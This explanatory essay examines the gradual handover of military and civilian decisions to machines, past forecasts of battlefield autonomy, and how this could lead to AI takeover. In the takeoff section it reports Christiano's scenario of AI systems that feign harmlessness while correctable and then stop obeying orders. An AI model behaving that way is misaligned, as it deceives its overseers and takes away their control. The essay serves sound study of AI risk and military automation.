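# Gradual handover of military and other decisions to machines, and whether it could precede a sudden AI takeover

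## The argument and the terms it uses

People have begun to let machines make decisions they once made themselves, such as when a warship's guns open fire. One view of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) is that humans could lose control of their affairs through many small transfers of this kind, starting in the armed forces. In a more familiar view, the loss of control comes suddenly, when AI systems outmanoeuvre their makers and seize power. Military writers raised the possibility of a gradual loss long before the present generation of AI. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Thomas Adams (2001) warned that new weapons would exceed humans' ability to direct them, and in some forecasts from that period, machines would be making battlefield decisions by about 2020.

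The idea also has a civilian form. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence step by step as machines replace them in the economy, culture and the state, without any AI plotting to seize power. The paper's title has become the usual name for this thesis.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Machines become better or faster than people at some decisions.
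2. Whoever delegates those decisions to machines gains an edge over whoever does not.
3. Each grant of authority is small and looks reasonable at the time.
4. The grants accumulate.
5. Humans could therefore lose control before any sudden seizure of power by AI, or without one.

The machine can be superior at a very narrow task without being intelligent in any wider sense. For example, Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the U.S. Navy first put on a ship in 1980, can by itself find, track and shoot at incoming missiles and check whether it has destroyed them.

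The argument depends much more on the competitive edge that machines provide. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight, and states that rely on humans for defence, to lose ground to rivals that cede control. *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024) similarly argues that political parties that use AI well will beat the laggards in elections. If this is right, nobody has to want the end result, since a general or chief executive who dislikes the trend still has to join it. But this is a forecast from the logic of competition, and it fails wherever the machine's decisions turn out worse than the human's or rivals manage to agree on limits.

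*In the Loop* (Singer, 2009) gives examples of how reasonable a single grant of authority to a machine can look. An armed robot that needs permission to fire is useless once the enemy cuts its radio link, so officers who dislike removing the human accept a backup mode for that one case. A sniper may escape in the seconds an operator takes to decide, so there is a case for letting the robot shoot back. Some grants are larger. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes the move from semi-automatic to automatic mode in the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile as a discontinuity, or significant jump, in what the system could do. People can notice and argue about a jump of that size, which they may not do with a series of exceptions.

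Researchers disagree more about whether grants accumulate. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems and concluded that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision as armed forces delegated more tasks, without policymakers ever stating this as policy. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that strengthens the trend. He argues that people also resist, organise and reverse course, and finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

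The premises also leave a gap between many local handovers of decisions and a general loss of control. A navy that lets software run its missile defences still decides where its ships go. Kulveit and colleagues fill this gap with two more claims. First, institutions serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers who might refuse an order, and this need shrinks as machines do the work. Second, institutions depend on one another, so a loss of economic influence soon becomes a loss of political influence. Without something like these claims, the premises establish only that humans could lose control of many particular decisions.

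### Authority, control and the loop

Decision authority is the recognised power to settle a matter, such as whether to fire, lend, arrest or promote. Armed forces treat it as something a superior can grant and divide. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes styles of command by how far they concentrate decision rights in a few people or spread them down the ranks. Handover is the transfer of decision authority from people to machines. It can happen formally, as when a navy approves an automatic firing mode, or by habit, as when officers stop questioning the machine's recommendations.

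Habit matters because someone can have formal control of a decision, meaning the official right to make it, without having effective control, which also requires the ability to understand the decision and change it in time. For weapons, Bode and Watts ask that operators know how the system picks targets and where it tends to err, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, weakens that scrutiny. Opacity does too. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, a machine that performs well but that nobody can audit "reduces command authority to observation". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in an interview with Filan (2021), compared the extreme case to a very rich person who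 gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing happen, and never finds out whom to hold accountable.

Writers on automation describe a human's role by its relation to a repeated loop of observing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop can only veto, because the machine acts unless someone stops it. A human out of the loop takes no part once the system has started. Which arrangement is practical depends largely on time. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) says that requiring approval suits decisions with long intervals between them, such as planning a trajectory, and that leaving the human out may suit a vehicle that cannot communicate regularly with an operator.

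A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends options but leaves final approval to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The official US definition, which *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* reproduces, includes weapons with a supervisor who can override them, so a weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, though officials often cite such a rule. The governing directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard.

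### The decision cycle

Military theory has a more exact version of the loop, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd divided into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot sees an aircraft, works out that it is hostile and turning to attack, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out. The manoeuvre changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. A side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists, which explains much of the military interest in automation. Machines can be used in any phase. Software that merges radar signals into a single picture does the observing and part of the orienting, even if a human still decides. The retired general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain used the word hyperwar for the extreme case of this automation. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes their definition of it as conflict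 in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the cycle, which then takes almost no time.

### A ship's missile defence in five steps

Suppose that a missile flying at 700 metres a second comes into view 28 kilometres from a warship. It will arrive in 40 seconds.

**The human fires.** An officer reads the radar, judges whether the contact is hostile, aims and shoots. She carries out all four phases of the cycle herself. She can hold fire, pick another target or wait for a better look, and is limited only by how fast she can act.

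**The human approves.** The ship acquires software that tracks contacts, ranks them and proposes a shot. Aegis, a combat system that the US Navy introduced in the 1980s, works roughly like this in its semi-automatic mode. According to NAVSEA, the command that equips the navy's ships, operators select the weapon while the computer calculates the timing and the point of interception. The officer is "in the loop", and the software is a "decision-support system". She can still refuse, delay or choose differently, but she now relies on what the software shows her, and if it has misclassified an airliner, she sees the wrong symbol on her screen.

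**The human can only veto.** If eight missiles arrive together and each approval takes ten seconds, the officer can approve only four shots before impact, even if the interceptors need no time to fly. This is a strong case for letting the system fire unless she objects. The US Department of Defense directive allows for this by exempting supervised weapons from its special senior review when they defend a crewed ship against incoming objects in a very fast or very large attack. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes an operator switching Phalanx to algorithmic fire in such a situation. An officer in this role, known as "on the loop", can stop the next shot or shut the system down, but she cannot take back a shot already in the air, as Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* explains. If she has no time to think before objecting, her control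 is only formal.

**The human sets the rules.** Before the battle, the officer tells the system to fire on anything that approaches from a given sector above a given speed without a friendly signal, and to take bombers before fighters. Aegis crews write conditions like these, and Singer reports that in one Aegis mode people set the priorities and the computer decides how to meet them. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) separates control by design from the power to terminate an engagement, and at this step the officer has only control by design. She can rewrite the rules before an attack or between attacks, but she can't decide on individual shots, so a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will survive only if she planned for that case beforehand.

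**The human sets only the goal.** The officer now tells the machine to keep the ship from being hit, and the machine chooses the targets, timing and rules. Aegis has a mode close to this, which the navy calls Casualty. The officer can change the goal or leave the system off.

Is that last step a loss of control? Officers have long given subordinates a purpose and left the method to them, a practice Western armies call mission command. Hepworth and colleagues think that commanding machines in a similar way would serve armed forces better than closely controlling each action. But mission command relies on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem. A human gunner ordered to protect the ship knows without being told that he may not sink a ferry to do so. Hepworth and colleagues give a mixed verdict, "Yes and No", on whether machines can meet a number of mission command's principles.

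Operating real ships is more complicated than the example. Singer notes that humans can override Aegis in any of its modes, so even Casualty formally leaves them a veto, and crews can change modes as the threat changes. The middle stages of the sequence already exist. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can all engage targets under defined conditions without a human firing each shot, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) criticizes political debate for treating such autonomy as a future prospect.

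### Takeoff, handover and takeover

Arguments about losing control to AI often conflate takeoff, handover and takeover, which can proceed at different speeds. Takeoff is the rise of AI ability from roughly human level to far above it. A hard takeoff lasts days to months, which is too short for institutions to respond. Handover here means the amount of decision authority that machines hold. In a takeover, humanity loses control of its future to AI systems, whether within hours or over a century.

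A machine's authority to act may not match its ability. Phalanx had authority to fire in 1980 with almost no ability outside its one task, while a laboratory may own a very capable model that nobody has put in charge of anything. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* describes the lag in civilian work as a "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Views on takeoff vary at least as much. In the 2021 interview, Christiano guessed that one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects a far more abrupt change, would see a good chance of one month.

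An AI takeover is hard to date. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people can no longer change where things are heading, and that this may come years before any AI is visibly in charge. He also allows that people might lose influence gradually over several years, so that no single date marks the loss.

A slow takeoff can end in a sudden takeover even if the machines' abilities and authority never jump. Suppose, using invented numbers, that machines take on another 5% of a country's essential functions each year, including its power grid, supply lines and air defences. Suppose also that people could recover from a general failure of the machines as long as they still ran more than 40% of those functions themselves. After twelve years the machines run 60% and people can no longer recover from such a failure, though nothing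 happens that day. In the fourteenth year a war or a cyberattack makes many of the systems fail together or stop following commands, and people lose control within hours.

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* gives a reason why systems might stop obeying at that moment. Training could produce some systems that seek influence for themselves. While people can still correct them, these systems do best by being useful and looking harmless. They lose that incentive once people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. Military leaders might then issue an order that nothing carries out. This argument is reasoning about incentives, and Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such systems.

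A gradual handover could relate to a sudden takeover in four ways. It could make a sudden takeover unnecessary, because people would already have given away whatever an AI might seize. It could create the conditions for one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes such a pathway, in which lesser disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. A hard takeoff could also happen before the handover has gone far, so that AI becomes able to seize control while people still make most decisions. Or the handover could cause failures small enough to survive, which would warn people and lead them to take the precautions that prevent a sudden takeover.

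## Forecasts that machines would make battlefield decisions by about 2020

Between 1992 and 2010, several engineers, officers and commentators predicted when robots and automatic decisions would arrive in war, and enough of those dates have passed to check the predictions. The boldest forecasters expected machines to find and attack targets by themselves by about 2020. None of the forecasters described here said that humans would stop making battlefield decisions by then, though a reader could easily get that impression by combining their forecasts.

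### What the forecasters expected

In *May the Smartest Machine Win*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1993) described warfare several decades into the 21st century. He expected combat aircraft to fly without pilots, partly because a crew cannot survive the sharpest manoeuvres, and weapons to fight each other within milliseconds. Human reflexes would be too slow to matter, and machines might eventually replace human decisions too, "at least on a tactical level". He expected people to still determine who won for another half century or so, because they would design the machines.

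The computer scientist Gregory Rawlins gave more definite dates in 1996, in *Shell-Shocked by Dr. Strangelove*, from *Moths to the Flame*. He noted that a soldier with a single-shot weapon decided to fire each bullet, while the crew of an early machine gun in 1870 decided once and fired more than a hundred in a minute. Rawlins thought computers would lengthen the sequence of actions that follows a human decision, as they took over a ship's or tank's propulsion and manoeuvres and then its tactics. He ruled this out for the next twenty years and doubted it for the next thirty. He expected machines to become capable warriors in thirty to fifty years, between 2026 and 2046. In the most extreme future he described, the only military decision people make is to start the war. He also thought that generals who grew up with pilots would not pay for aircraft without them, which would delay the change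 until those generals retired.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would overtake human intelligence and that a machine takeover was therefore close to inevitable. He thought arms races would push armed forces to give robotic weapons more autonomy. According to the book's blurb, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years and be more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty. The second forecast would be hard to get wrong because it spans 2007 to 2047, and it concerns intelligence rather than who makes decisions in battle.

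Military planners tended to pick nearer dates. One of the earliest of these forecasts is in STAR 21, a 1992 study of future technologies for the US Army. According to *The Coming of 'Killer Robots'* (Coker, 2013), the study concluded that unmanned systems would probably replace the tank as the core weapon of the 21st century, and that robots would be running and walking on the battlefield by 2020.

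The closest match to the strong claim about 2020 is *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on the Battlefields of 2020* (2000), by Vincent van Joolen, a US Navy commander then studying at the Army War College. He imagined large computers that would analyse the whole battle and recommend moves, and groups of robots the size of birds, rodents or fish, some of which would search for enemy forces and destroy them. In a fierce skirmish, the human commander could switch the main computer to "a battle automatic mode", in which it would call in fire by itself. He dated this mode to 2020, but wrote only that machines might "eventually" make tactical and operational decisions too, as the speed of battle overwhelmed human reactions.

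In *Technology and Command*, published the same year, the Air Force officer William McClure (2000) went further and described a "machine commander" that would make command decisions and carry them out instead of advising a human. He gave no date but thought it would be feasible "in the near future", because its parts already existed or were in development: supercomputers, combat simulations that model how commanders decide, planning software, and data links to sensors and weapons. A human supervisor would hold a kill switch, on the assumption that there would be time to use it. McClure wanted machine command only for the times and missions where nothing else could keep pace with the enemy. He called the question of who is responsible for a machine's decisions "an intractable problem".

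Adams's 2001 article attributed the decline of human decision-making to speed and data overload, but his forecast is harder to date. In the passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted in 2014, he wrote, without giving a date, that future generations may regard tactical warfare as "properly the business of machines and not appropriate for people at all". American politicians had by then set some firm dates, but for uncrewed vehicles rather than machine decisions. In mid-2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. The armed forces missed both goals.

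Project Alpha, a team at US Joint Forces Command that looked for new military ideas, published a 2003 report whose content was milder than its title, *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop*. According to AFCEA's *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, the team thought that autonomous, networked robots might be the norm by 2025, but its leader, Gordon Johnson, said they would not replace humans on the battlefield. Commanders would give the robots broad missions, and the robots would make decisions within rules of engagement that people had programmed. This resembles the stage in the ship missile defence example where the officer sets the rules and the system picks the shots.

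In 2008, Doug Few and Bill Smart of Washington University in St. Louis estimated that the US military might be 30 percent robotic by 2020. Live Science's *Will the U.S. Have a Droid Army* quotes Smart explaining that the military's idea of a robot included self-driving trucks. At the time, people operated all the army's robots by remote control, and Smart wanted to keep a human to "hit the button" on any weapon.

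John Pike, who ran the website GlobalSecurity.org, predicted in a January 2009 *Washington Post* article that within a decade the US Army would field armed robots far more intelligent than humans, all of them deadly snipers that would fire without hesitation. The legal scholar Kenneth Anderson quoted the passage in Opinio Juris's *John Pike on "Stone-Cold Robot Killers on the Battlefield"* (2009) and called the timetable "simply not imaginable". He expected armies to use robots first for supply and other support work, so that only the people who shoot would remain exposed to danger.

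The US Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010) lists a move "From Control to Autonomy" among its themes for the two decades to 2030, and one of its grand challenges for researchers is to build trusted, highly autonomous decision-making systems. It is more a research programme than a prediction that commanders would give up decisions, and its foreword presents automation as a way to make airmen more effective.

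Van Joolen kept a human in control, Project Alpha aimed at 2025, and Rawlins doubted that machines would be ready before 2026. Someone could still arrive at the claim that humans would decide nothing by 2020 by combining van Joolen's date, Project Alpha's title, the theme of Adams's article and Rawlins's description of a war in which people make only the decision to start.

### Van Joolen's calculation

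Van Joolen is unusual among these writers in showing his arithmetic. He started with two estimates of how fast the brain processes information. One, extrapolated from the retina, was 10¹⁴ bits per second, and the other, based on electron micrographs, was 10¹⁹. He treated one bit per second as roughly equal to one hertz of computer speed. On that scale he put Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, at 10¹² in 1998, and an ordinary personal computer at 10⁹ in 2000. Then he assumed that computer speed would double every year. The number of years to parity with the brain is therefore the number of doublings:

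years = log₂(brain speed ÷ computer speed)

For Deep Blue and the lower estimate of the brain, this is log₂(100), or about 6.6 years, which gives 2005. The table below shows all four of his results. Its last column repeats the calculation with a doubling every eighteen months, the rate he attributed to Gordon Moore before adopting a faster one.

| Starting point | Brain speed (bits per second) | Doublings needed | Parity, doubling yearly | Parity, doubling every 18 months |
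|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 6.6 | 2005 | 2008 |
| Deep Blue, 1998 | 10¹⁹ | 23.3 | 2022 | 2033 |
| PC, 2000 | 10¹⁴ | 16.6 | 2017 | 2025 |
| PC, 2000 | 10¹⁹ | 33.2 | 2034 | 2050 |

The two estimates of the brain's power differ by a factor of 100,000, which alone moves the date of parity by 17 years. Van Joolen cautiously used the higher estimate for his picture of 2020. On that estimate, a supercomputer would have about half the brain's power and a PC a ten-thousandth of it. He expected machines to far outperform people on a small number of tasks, but not to be as intelligent as people.

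The assumption of yearly doubling failed for PCs. Over twenty years it implies a millionfold gain, to 10¹⁵, but a fast desktop processor in 2020 had a clock speed of about 5 gigahertz, or 5 × 10⁹. Processors could also do much more in parallel by then, but even a top graphics card performed only about 4 × 10¹³ operations per second. Supercomputers came closer to the forecast. The fastest in 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about a tenth of what the calculation implies for supercomputers. These comparisons are rough, because an arithmetic operation, a bit and a clock cycle are different things.

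The inference from speed to ability failed more seriously. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, the year van Joolen gave for parity on the lower estimate, and it could do almost nothing that a brain does. He should have seen the problem in his own figures for memory. He put the brain's capacity at 2.5 gigabytes, which by his account computers had exceeded in the 1990s, yet no computer of that decade had anything like human knowledge or judgement. Researchers still needed methods that could turn computing power into ability. The most important turned out to be neural networks trained on very large amounts of data, which began to win image-recognition contests decisively in 2012. To his credit, van Joolen thought that brain-like parallel processing was probably the right path and noted the renewed interest in neural networks, but he derived his dates from hardware alone.

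The calculation also has no bearing on whether a commander would let a capable machine decide. McClure did discuss this, in a long section on responsibility, law and the bond between officers and troops, but he treated the technical obstacles as ones that could be overcome. His hardware dates were also too early. He expected a processor capable of 1,000 trillion operations per second by 2004, but no supercomputer sustained that speed until 2008.

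### The record in 2020

Whether the forecasts came true depends on what they meant. They could mean that robots would be common in armed forces, that some weapons would choose targets without human help, or that humans would make no battlefield decisions.

| Forecast | Robots common | Some weapons choose targets unaided | Humans decide nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 21 (1992) | By 2020 | None reported | None reported |
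| *Moths to the Flame* (1996) | 2016 to 2026 | From about 2026 | Possible, no date |
| van Joolen (2000) | By 2020 | By 2020 | Not forecast |
| Project Alpha (2003) | By 2025 | By 2025, within programmed rules | Denied |
| Few and Smart (2008) | 30 percent by 2020 | Smart opposed it | Smart opposed it |
| Pike (2009) | By 2019 | By 2019 | Not forecast |
| **Record in 2020** | **True** | **True for narrow tasks** | **False** |

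Robots were common by 2020. A defence analyst at Brookings (2018), who in 2000 had forecast a "high" but not revolutionary pace of change for robotics, admitted that he had been too cautious and counted some 20,000 unmanned vehicles of various types. Nobody can properly score the figure of 30 percent, because its meaning depends on whether, for example, a hand-thrown drone counts the same as a tank. STAR 21's running and walking robots had not reached combat. More importantly, a drone with a remote pilot makes few decisions, so the number of robots is little evidence of how much authority people had handed to machines.

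By 2020, some weapons had been choosing targets unaided for decades. Phalanx could do it in 1980. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches one on its stored list. Van Joolen and Pike expected machines to go further and hunt enemy forces across an open battlefield.

The best-known candidate is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and flies into its target. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on the previous year's fighting in Libya, where forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down convoys and fleeing soldiers, and that the autonomous ones needed no link to an operator once launched. Many newspapers took this to be the first time a machine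 had decided to kill a person, but the panel did not say whether any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in a particular attack, and it did not identify anyone killed by one. STM, the manufacturer, said that the drone attacks only when an operator tells it to. The episode may have been the first of its kind, but the evidence for the Harpy and Phalanx is far better.

The forecast that humans would decide nothing was far from correct. In November 2020, Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* argued that progress in prediction does not necessarily let machines replace human decision makers. Machines may be able to replace them where the problem is well defined and relevant data is plentiful. Intercepting a missile meets both conditions much better than planning a campaign does. Still, counting every decision that a human formally approved as a human decision would overstate the human share.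 Singer had already described cases in which the person "in the loop" held only a veto, which military personnel were unwilling to use against a computer they considered quicker and better.

In at least one area, machines had meanwhile become able to make combat decisions that they had no authority to make. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest between programs that fly a simulated F-16 in close combat. The winning program, made by Heron Systems, then faced an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger and won all five rounds. American Security Project cites this victory as a sign of what AI could do by then. The program had advantages in the simulation. It was given its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft must work out from its sensors, and it took head-on gun shots that pilots avoid in training because they risk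 a collision. Even so, it chose manoeuvres better than a professional did, and these are tactical decisions of the kind that Adams had in mind. No air force responded by giving such a program authority to fight.

### Two sceptics

Coker, a professor of international relations in London, wrote in 2013 that the robots forecast in STAR 21 and Project Alpha had not arrived and would not for some time, because "Progress in robotics is painfully slow." As of 2020, he was right about legged robots. But he doubted only the timetable. He called robotics the future of war and bet that within thirty years, possibly sooner, computers would be able to think for themselves and share their thoughts with people. Language models that generate written explanations of their reasoning appeared well within that period, though people still argue about whether they think. Coker was less sceptical about robots in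 factories than in armies, and opened his essay with the news that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn would have a million robots at work by 2015, a target it missed by a wide margin.

Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030*, argued that computers would have to outpace people who use computers, not just people working alone. In chess tournaments, human players with fairly simple programs had beaten specialised supercomputers. At PayPal, automatic fraud detection had failed until programmers built software to help human analysts search the data. Google's self-driving cars could not reliably find a traffic light unless programmers told them where it was. Herr concluded that planning, intelligence analysis and command would "almost certainly stay within the human realm", and that brains would still substantially outperform computers at the highest cognitive tasks in 2030.

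Two of those examples were out of date by the end of the decade. The best chess programs by then gained little or nothing from a human partner, and drivers could buy cars whose cameras recognised traffic lights. The forecast about the highest cognitive tasks already looks wrong for mathematics and programming, four years before its target date. But humans were still in command in 2020, as he expected.

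Herr's arguments that have lasted apply even to capable machines. An enemy who can break into an autonomous system may turn it into a liability, and without people nearby a commander may not find out. Herr gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a computer's report of American missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had caused a false alarm. Herr also points to the law, which has settled ways of dealing with a soldier's mistake but not a machine's, to the place of bravery and skill in military culture, and to cost, since hundreds of people supported each drone mission. These obstacles can keep authority with humans long after machines are able to make the decisions, and they help to explain why AlphaDogfight changed so little at first. They could also weaken. *Moths to the Flame* predicted that cultural resistance would fade as one generation of generals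 replaced another.

### Whether a missed date refutes the trend

Project Alpha's date of 2025 has also passed, and most military drones still needed human control that year. A missed date shows that the forecaster misjudged the pace, but not whether decision authority is moving slowly from people to machines or not moving at all.

If people who believe in the trend excused every missed date in this way, no evidence could count against them, so they need to say what they would not expect to see. The idea that competition forces a handover would be in serious doubt if machines clearly outperformed humans at some military decision, several rival armed forces owned such machines, and none of them had handed the decision over after ten or fifteen years. It would also be in serious doubt if armed forces that keep humans in the loop repeatedly defeated more automated opponents.

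Lasting reversals would also count against the trend, and Herr describes one that looked lasting. In the 1960s American planners decided that radar and air-to-air missiles had made dogfighting skill unimportant. They largely dropped the training and bought the F-4 fighter without an internal gun. Over Vietnam the US Navy and Air Force then lost one aircraft for every two they shot down. The Navy blamed training and set up the school known as TOPGUN, and from 1970 to 1973 it shot down more than twelve aircraft for each one it lost. The Air Force worked on its missiles and aircraft instead and did not improve. Combat had shown within a few years that the planners were wrong to think technology had displaced human skill. But the Navy kept its missiles, and the reversal lasted only as long as humans were better at close-range dogfighting, the skill at which Heron's program beat a human pilot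 fifty years later.

The most direct test would be to measure how often software picks the target in an attack and how long a person has to stop it. Between 1980 and 2020 these figures probably changed little outside air defence and radar-hunting weapons, which weakens the case for expecting a steady handover. It is hard to be more certain because armed forces publish almost no such data.

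## Why armed forces hand decisions to machines

Armed forces automated air defences and radar-hunting weapons decades before most other weapons. Speed and lost communications are two reasons to hand over such decisions, since a human operator might respond too late or be out of reach. Armed forces also collect more data than their staff can read, have too few operators for the drones they want to fly, and face rivals who may automate first. These pressures apply to different decisions, and some give little reason to let a machine choose whom to attack.

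### Speed

The curve of the Earth hides a missile that flies just above the waves until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which a ship's radar can first see it is roughly

distance = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 3 metres, this gives about 25 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 83 seconds. At 1,000 metres a second it takes 25.

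The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose they must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away to keep debris from striking the ship, and their interceptor needs five seconds to get there. They then have 62 seconds to fire at the slower missile and 15 seconds to fire at the faster one.

A person can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, so even 15 seconds is plenty of time for a simple reaction. Identifying a radar contact takes much longer. In 1988 the captain of the USS Vincennes had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The slower missile would have hit his ship more than two minutes before he decided. He also made the wrong decision and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Planning an attack takes longer still. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than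 humans can* (2025), staff in a US Air Force experiment called DASH-2 took about 16 minutes to write three plans for striking targets, while software wrote ten in about eight seconds.

In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), Ousborne wanted ships' crews to manage their weapons through rules set beforehand, because they could not expect to react to each missile in real time. He also observed that missile designers study defences and respond with missiles that fly lower and faster or arrive together. A defender who automates to gain a few seconds may therefore lose them to the next generation of missiles.

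Few military decisions outside missile defence have such a deadline. A general choosing which bridge to bomb tomorrow, or where to send a brigade, has hours or days. Automation is also only one way to gain time. By the same formula, a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the missile from over 230 kilometres away, which leaves almost four minutes to respond even if the missile travels at 1,000 metres a second.

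### Volume of data

Drones, satellites and intercepted signals produce more material than analysts can examine, so armed forces use software to decide what deserves attention. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain worked through an example for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. The US Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike. When a new target appears, someone has to find out which missiles have enough fuel and the right warhead to attack it. Cummings and Guerlain thought a computer should do this search and just tell the operator the result.

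They did not want the program to choose the missile, because the best choice might depend on information it lacked, such as an intelligence report that another target would soon appear. They also tested paper versions of the display on 64 students, with and without recommended solutions, and found that more automation did not necessarily improve performance. Results from students using paper displays are weak evidence about trained crews, but the distinction between searching and choosing is useful because it shows how a machine can do most of the work while people still make the decision.

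However, software also adds to the material that staff must review. According to Air University, programs from two companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute checking each solution from just one program would need more than 100 hours. In practice, staff would need more software to rank the solutions, and an officer who read only the top five would be letting that software rule out the rest.

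Demand for new targets grows during a war. A former senior US military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces have worked through their prepared list of targets and start asking how fast they can generate more, which can lead to hurried approvals. But the volume of data explains the spread of decision-support systems much better than the spread of autonomous weapons, because a system can find and rank targets without having authority to fire.

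### Lost communications

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks the ethical case against autonomous weapons is strong enough to support a ban, but he also sees powerful military reasons for removing operators. One reason is that remote control requires a communications link. Long-range drones send large amounts of data by satellite, which limits how many can fly at once and means that only countries with access to satellites can use them. In a war between major powers, those satellites would be among the first targets. Submarines have to stay silent to avoid detection, so an operator could hardly control an underwater drone in combat.

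Because a machine can lose its link to its operator, someone must decide in advance what it will do if that happens. It could return home, attack a target that a person chose before launch, or look for a new target. Only the last option gives the machine the choice of what to attack. Cruise missiles have long flown to coordinates chosen before launch without anyone steering them. Engineers can also protect the link. Russian and Ukrainian forces have flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so the pilot keeps control despite radio jamming.

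Sparrow argues that a weapon that acts alone in easy cases and asks a human about hard ones gives up much of the benefit of autonomy, because it again needs a working communications link and has to wait for an answer. It would also have to recognise which cases are hard, which he thinks takes as much ethical understanding as resolving them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that autonomy is most valuable when communications fail, data is overwhelming or commanders have to act fast, but that current AI is also most fragile, and people are least able to correct it, under these conditions. An armed force may therefore feel the most pressure to trust a machine in situations where it has done the least testing.

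### Cost and staffing

Sparrow's other reasons are the speed of combat, especially in the air, and the trouble and expense of employing operators, who need training, salaries and medical care. Most of a drone flight is boring, and tired crews cause accidents. Software that can take off, land and fly the uneventful hours in between would reduce costs and mistakes.

How much autonomy saves depends on how many drones one person can run. Suppose each drone needs a minute of attention after every four minutes of flying alone. One operator can then manage at most five. Managing fifty would require drones that fly alone for 49 minutes at a time. The practical limit is lower, since several drones may need help at once. In the experiment behind *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, one operator ran four highly autonomous drones. The researchers worried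 that an operator who divides attention badly would leave drones waiting, so that they miss their times on target. Automated advice can reduce the operator's workload, but too much of it may weaken her grasp of the situation.

Armed forces save on staff mostly by automating flight, navigation and search. Approving an attack takes up very little of a long patrol, so removing human approval saves almost no labour. Mass attacks are an exception, because if a hundred drones reach their targets in the same minute, a single operator has 0.6 seconds for each. The force must then hire many more operators, let one operator approve the targets as a group, or leave the choice to the machines.

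### Rivalry

Competition can push even a reluctant government to automate. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, has said that the department used too little AI in the past and now needs to adopt it quickly throughout its workforce (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*).

A simple game shows how rivalry could lead two states, A and B, to an outcome neither wants. Each chooses whether to automate or keep humans in charge, without knowing the other's choice. Higher numbers are better, and A's result is listed first.

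| | B keeps humans in charge | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps humans in charge** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps humans in charge, A gets 4 if it automates and 3 if it doesn't. If B automates, A gets 2 if it automates and 1 if it doesn't. So A does better by automating whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both automate and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept humans in charge.

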